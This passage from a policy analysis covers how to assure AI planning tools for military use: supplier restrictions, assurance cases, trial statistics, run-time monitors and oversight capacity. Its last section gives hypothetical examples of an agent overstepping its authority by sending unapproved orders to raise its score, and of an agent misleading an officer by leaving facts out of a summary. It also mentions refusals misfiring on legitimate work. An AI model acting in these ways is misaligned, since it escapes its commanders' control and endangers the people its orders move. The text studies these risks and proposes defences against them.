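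Others would adopt each tool only within limits that tests support. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, said that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). At the river, a headquarters might let software allocate drones on surveyed routes in good weather, and plan by hand in a storm. The last reviewer then has less to catch, because the limits already exclude many of the situations in which the tool fails. The drawbacks are delay and false security. An enemy can push a force outside the tested conditions, and a unit under fire may use the tool anyway.

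A third group would exclude AI from some decisions. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). Agreement is widest on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. A similar rule for planning might allow software to calculate routes and fuel, but forbid it to rank plans by how many civilian deaths are acceptable. These tasks are hard to separate, because a program that removes options based on fuel use can leave the commander with only the deadliest one. Excluding AI could also lead to more deaths wherever software would have judged better than people.

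The first two groups disagree mainly about how much evidence should come before use, so better test results could bring them together. The evidence on reviewers favours tested limits, because people often miss faults that are hidden or that they have no time to look for. Test results will not satisfy everyone in the third group, because some of its members object to a machine deciding who dies even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person.

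### Limits set by the supplier

Companies that make AI models can also restrict their use. Anthropic sought to bar the Pentagon from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded the freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply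 Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A supplier knows things about its model that a headquarters doesn't, such as how it was trained and where it failed in testing. That is a good reason for a supplier to refuse uses it considers unreliable. But a company is outside the chain of command, and voters can't remove its directors. Armed forces also need to know that a tool will work when they depend on it. Trump's memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

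The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since it targets companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy and lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year. It leaves open whether a single contract clause would count.

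Lawyers can read a contract's limits before an operation, and the software keeps running if somebody violates them. A refusal built into the model takes effect at the moment of use and can misfire. A model trained to avoid helping with attacks might refuse to plan the river evacuation because the request mentions gunfire. The two courts saw this risk differently. The judge in California found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary.

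Anthropic's two restrictions might not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to draft plans for a person to approve. Whether a weapon that carries out such a plan counts as "fully autonomous" depends on how well the person can check the plan before approving it. For its limit to have practical effect, a supplier would have to specify the review it expects, such as how long an officer gets for each target and what the screen must show. The Pentagon would probably see that as a company writing military procedures.

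## What assurance of a planning system would take

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions. A headquarters that has it knows roughly how often its planning software produces a bad plan, in what conditions that figure holds, and what will happen when a bad plan gets through. The published trials don't provide enough evidence for this. In the DASH experiments, for instance, the Air Force scored tools that companies had built in two weeks, and it hasn't published the scoring rules.

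### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its purpose. Suppose the specification for the river planner forbids any flight longer than the aircraft's fuel allows, and the planner never schedules one. The planner passes verification, but it fails validation if the evacuation also needs an unbroken radio link that the specification leaves out.

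Verification is harder for software that learns. Engineers can normally trace a requirement to the code that carries it out. Machine learning often prevents this, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936. No single part of a language model corresponds to a rule about fuel, for example, so engineers have to judge from the model's behaviour whether it follows the rule.

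An assurance case consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for American defence AI, the evidence ranges from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports, and teams are expected to maintain the case for as long as the system is in use.

A short case for the river planner might begin with the claim that, in daytime evacuations over surveyed ground, no more than one approved plan in 1,000 will strand people or aircraft. Five smaller claims could support it.

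| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner calculates fuel correctly | A separate program recalculates 3,000 test missions | Two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake | Both may use the same fuel table |
| The facts in the plan are current | Inspection dates and drone photographs | A road that was open this morning is still open | A flood or an attack can close it in minutes |
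| The planner copes with conditions at the river | Simulated evacuations with wind and jamming | The simulation resembles the river | Few real evacuations exist for comparison |
| Staff catch most of the remaining bad plans | Exercises with planted errors | Staff check as carefully in an operation as in an exercise | There are few exercises, and a real staff may be more hurried |
| Aircraft get home if the plan fails | Flight tests of an automatic return | The base remains usable | The enemy may attack the base |

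The claims about the simulation and the staff are the weakest. The evidence for both may be sound, but its relevance to a real operation is mostly assumed. Developers may be tempted to keep adding evidence for the fuel claim because it is the easiest to test. If fuel errors spoil at most 0.1% of plans and out-of-date records spoil 2%, running ten times as many fuel tests could lower the total by only about 0.09 percentage points, while halving the number of out-of-date records would lower it by a full point.

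*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that participants in a German project doubted that different auditors would always reach the same verdict on the same assurance case. Under the project's approach, the supplier, manufacturer and operator would build one case together, but suppliers may want to hide the inner workings of their part. If a headquarters couldn't see how the river planner ranks its options, it would have to take part of the argument on trust.

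### Checking a plan, testing the planner and testing the team

Checking a single plan shows whether it works, given the data. Testing the planner over many missions shows how often it produces bad plans. Testing the people and software together shows how often they issue a bad order.

A good result on one of these doesn't carry over to the others. One flawless plan is very little evidence that later ones will be sound. A planner with an excellent record can still get the fuel figure wrong in a particular plan, so JSP 936 recommends that an expert check the output whenever AI supports an important or risky decision.

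The planning system that produces the fewest bad plans may not lead to the fewest bad orders, because staff catch some faults more easily than others. Suppose 3% of one system's plans are bad, but the faults are obvious and staff catch 80% of them. About 0.6% of the plans they approve would be faulty. If another system produces only 1% bad plans, but the faults are subtle and staff catch 20% of them, about 0.8% of approved plans would be faulty. The second system would do better in a test of the software alone, but the headquarters would issue fewer bad orders with the first.

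JSP 936 requires developers to keep three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one to decide when it has learned enough, and one that a separate team uses to verify it. Otherwise the planner could score well because it was trained on the test data. Larwood and colleagues suggest further questions, including whether performance declines gradually or collapses near the edge of the operational design domain, the conditions the designers had in mind. For the river planner, those conditions might be daylight, surveyed roads and winds below 30 knots.

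Testing the team requires real staff, because some failures come from how people use the output. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. If an officer approves 200 plans in a row, the planner may be very good, or the officer may have stopped reading the plans. Testers should also measure workload, fatigue and frustration, often with surveys because no other method is available, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

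### How many trials are enough

Suppose a planner fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The statistical rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate of a system that has completed n trials without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, n trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 10% after 30 failure-free trials, 1% after 300, and 1 in 1,000 after about 3,000. If one trial fails, reaching the 1 in 1,000 bound takes about 4,700 trials.

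A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a planning system produces valid plans. If 32 of 33 plans are valid, the score is 97%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 84% to 99.9%, or from roughly one bad plan in six to one in 1,300. These numbers are illustrative, not the Air Force's own.

The time needed for 3,000 trials depends on what is being tested. A planner that takes ten seconds per plan needs a little over eight hours. If assessors spend two minutes on each plan, they need 100 hours, which five people can manage in half a week. But if each trial occupies a full planning staff for two hours, the total is 6,000 hours, or 750 eight-hour days. A headquarters that runs 60 team trials in a year without a failure can claim a failure rate below about 5%. Testing alone therefore can't support a claim of 1 in 1,000 for the staff in the river case.

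Trials also count for less when they resemble each other. If testers write ten missions and run 300 variations of each, they have 3,000 results but only ten basic situations. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r],

where m is the number of variations per mission and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With r at only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 97, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%. If r is 1, they are worth ten.

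### Enemies, simulations and updates

A bound on the failure rate applies to the mix of situations in the test, and an enemy can change that mix. Suppose a planner passes all 3,000 trials, which supports a bound of about 0.1%, but 30 of the trials involved radio jamming. For missions with jamming, the evidence supports a bound of only about 10%. An enemy who learns that jamming confuses the planner will jam every time, and the 0.1% bound will no longer apply. More random trials would lower the 10% bound slowly, because few of them would involve jamming. Testers can learn more by playing the enemy and searching for failures, though a search that finds none doesn't give a bound on the failure rate.

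Most trials have to take place in simulation. DOT&E considers live testing of every combat scenario "simply not feasible" and wants testers to keep comparing simulations with physical tests. A simulation that wrongly passes 2% of plans will keep doing so however many times it runs. If testers fly 60 missions and the simulation predicts every outcome correctly, they can claim that it errs less than about 5% of the time. A planner that has passed 3,000 simulated missions would then have a real failure rate below roughly 5.1%, and nearly all of that figure comes from uncertainty about the simulation. It also assumes that the 60 flights covered the same range of conditions as the simulated missions. Simulated opponents have the same limitation. In the IFPV study, the opponent had learned from the simulator that scored the plans.

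After a software update, a planner's old test results may no longer apply. JSP 936 requires teams to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update, because training a model on new material can make it lose an ability it had. A developer could repeat 3,000 software trials for each version, since they take only days, but team trials limit how thoroughly each version can be tested. If the planner changes every month and the headquarters runs five team trials on each version, five trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 45% on the failure rate.

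A planning system can also become unreliable without any change to its software. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that a model that tested well can fail six months into use because its data or the enemy has changed. Because of this risk, JSP 936 requires monitoring at "an appropriate rate". One way to choose the rate is the rule of three. If the share of bad plans rises to 5%, staff must thoroughly check about 60 plans to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. That takes about 60 days at one plan a day, or three days at 20 plans a day.

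### Run-time assurance

Since no test can cover everything, engineers can add protection that works during the mission. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it at set limits. A monitor for the relay drone's battery could work as follows.

1. The monitor checks the remaining battery time once a minute.
2. It calculates how much the drone needs to get home. Suppose the flight home takes 12 minutes in calm air, the worst expected headwind would make it one and a half times as long, and the commander wants five minutes in reserve. The drone could also fly a minute further away before the next check. The limit is then 1.5 × (12 + 1) + 5 + 1 = 25.5 minutes.
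3. If more than 25.5 minutes remain, the tactics engine keeps control.
4. Otherwise, the monitor takes over and flies the drone home by a route that engineers have tested separately.

Engineers can trust this arrangement without understanding the tactics engine. However badly the engine chooses, the drone gets home with its reserve, provided the battery gauge is right, the wind stays within the assumed limit, the monitor and autopilot work, and the route and base are usable. Engineers can test those conditions much more thoroughly than they can test a neural network. A similar monitor could keep two aircraft 500 metres apart, but it would need to start a turn early enough to allow for their closing speed and the delay before the aircraft respond.

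Crewed aircraft already have something similar. Since 2014 the U.S. Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that takes control and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground, and the service credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI can create risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. It considers it impossible for now to prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means protection built into a system's design, such as a run-time monitor.

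A monitor can guarantee a limit only if somebody can measure the quantity and state the limit in advance, as with fuel, distance, altitude or a boundary on a map. Nobody can measure a plan's wisdom this way, so a monitor can stop the drone from running out of power but can't check whether the commander should have sent people across the river that day. It may even work against the plan, because sending the drone home before its power runs out breaks the radio link between the banks.

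Limits can also conflict. The battery monitor may send the drone home along a route that the separation monitor blocks because the helicopter is there. Designers have to decide which limit comes first and test the combination. Margins can be too generous. If the battery monitor allows for a gale on every flight, the drone will often return early, and its operators may ask someone to switch the monitor off.

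### Failure, logs and rollback

Under JSP 936, assurance must cover what a system does outside its design conditions, and teams should consider whether it ought to "fail safe" or "fail operational". Suppose the river planner loses its weather feed. It could fail safe by stopping and displaying the reason, or fail operational by continuing to plan with larger fuel margins and displaying the age of the last forecast. The worst response is to continue as before with a three-hour-old forecast. Stopping can be less safe than continuing, since a staff without a plan at three in the afternoon may not get people across the river before dark.

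Logs let investigators reconstruct a failure. For each plan, a useful log would record the software version, the data and instructions the system received, the options it ranked, any changes by staff, and how long the approving officer had the plan open. A commander who saw repeated three-second approvals would know, before any accident, that officers were not reviewing the plans properly. The headquarters should store the log where neither the planning system nor its users can edit it.

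Version control needs to cover more than a planner's model, because changing a prompt, a fuel table or a map can alter its plans as much as a new model would. JSP 936 requires teams to keep all data that influences the output under the same kind of control as the AI, and to show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantial change to the processor or operating system.

If an update goes wrong, staff can roll back to the last approved version only if somebody has kept a working copy. If a headquarters rents the model over a network, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. Rolling back also doesn't recall orders that the faulty version has already issued. If that version has sent six buses towards a closed bridge, staff will need the log to trace every order and contact the drivers.

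### Rules and capacity in 2025 and 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He calls for measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but names no measure of harmful errors.

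The Department of Defense manual *DoDM 5000.101* (December 2024) gives procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But because it is a departmental manual, the new board could presumably waive any parts that no law requires.

The office responsible for independent testing, DOT&E, has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" as the reason. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in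 fiscal 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed to that.

Some of the remaining staff now oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields they don't know well, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes. Fast-tracked planning software could therefore reach a headquarters without an independent test.

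JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, covers software such as tools for course-of-action development, task allocation between crewed and uncrewed units, and mission tactics engines. Teams must demonstrate that a system behaves safely outside its design conditions and monitor it in use, and they must not adopt AI where the uncertainty presents too much risk. But the ministry says the directive is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet, and teams may tailor requirements they cannot meet. By 2025 each of the ministry's component organisations had nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). CSIS notes that the duty to monitor AI has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms.

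NATO relies mainly on its members for assurance. In 2021 the allies agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The principle on reliability calls for well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life, under existing NATO or national certification procedures. A NATO board began work on a certification standard in 2023. NATO said that its purchase of Maven in 2025 took only six months. An allied headquarters may therefore run one planning system while its members apply different standards for adequate testing. Sharing test results would help, provided each ally said which version it had tested and in what conditions.

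### When waiting costs lives

Hegseth's argument for speed is a serious one, because if a planning tool would get wounded soldiers out sooner, some of them will die while it waits for approval. JSP 936 also accepts that a tool may not need to be perfect, since a team may be able to argue that it poses no more risk than the people or system it replaces. An approval process that blocks every tool with a 5% failure rate would be hard to defend if the staff's own plans fail 20% of the time.

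People who want systems to pass checks before use reply that a fault in widely used software can do great harm before anyone notices it. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were already in service.

Suppose a tool would save s lives a month, and testing takes t months. Let p be the chance that it has a serious fault, c the chance that testing finds the fault, and L the number of deaths the fault would cause. Waiting saves more lives than it costs if

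p × c × L > t × s.

If a planning tool would save two lives a month and a serious fault in it would kill 100 people, a six-month test that finds 80% of serious faults is worthwhile only when p, the probability of such a fault, is above 15%. For a one-month test that finds only half the faults, the threshold falls to 4%. Making tests quicker can therefore do more good than either skipping them or using the longest one.

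The calculation depends on p, which nobody knows before testing, so an official who waives the test is relying on a guess, perhaps based on similar tools. It also leaves out who might die. Delay mainly endangers the force that wants the tool, while a planning error can kill civilians who had no say in the risk.

Some institutions are trying to make testing faster. DOT&E wants to use data from developers' own trials and early use, and to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner. GAO has recommended repeated, integrated tests with "digital twins", detailed virtual copies of a system. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends test safety rules that reflect the lower risk to life when nobody is aboard. That reasoning applies better to a relay drone over an empty range than to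 a planning system whose orders move people.

A headquarters could also require different levels of evidence before using a tool, depending on what the tool can do. A short test could be enough to try a tool that drafts plans for comparison with the staff's own, because nobody acts on the drafts. A tool whose plan the staff will use needs team trials. A tool that sends orders needs the most evidence, since an error can take effect before anyone sees it.

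### Agents that act outside their authorised scope

Developers and evaluators found in 2026 that frontier AI agents sometimes go beyond what people have authorised. A planning agent could do this without any hostile instruction. Suppose a headquarters tells an agent to draft plans for the river evacuation and scores it on how many people get across before dark. If the agent finds it can also message the bus drivers, it might send them off before anyone approves the plan, because an earlier start raises its score.

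The headquarters could tell the agent not to send orders, but that won't help if the agent misreads or ignores the instruction. Using many agents at once also makes the usual statistics from testing less reliable. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, so a lack of failures among agents tested one at a time may be little evidence of how hundreds will behave when they can communicate.

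The Pentagon's Agent Network project covers agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so each agent's level of access will matter. If an agent can only write drafts, a harmful plan does damage only if a person approves it. An agent with access to the tasking system could send orders that nobody approved, or change an order after the commander approved it.

The limit on the agent's authority should therefore be enforced by something outside the agent. The system that carries orders could accept only those with an officer's digital signature for the exact text. If the agent then changed the departure time, the signature would no longer match and the system would reject the order. The officer's signing key would have to be on a device the agent can't access. For routine moves, the commander could approve limits in advance and a run-time monitor could enforce them, for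 example by letting the agent move the relay drone within two kilometres of the river and holding every other order for a person to approve.

These controls stop unauthorised orders, but an agent could still mislead an officer into signing one, for example by leaving the cracked bridge out of its summary, so the officer needs access to the original reports. Testers can check these safeguards by giving agents missions that they could finish sooner by breaking a rule. They should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because an agent that tries to break a rule 50 times in 3,000 runs is a poor candidate for more authority, even if the controls stopped it every time.
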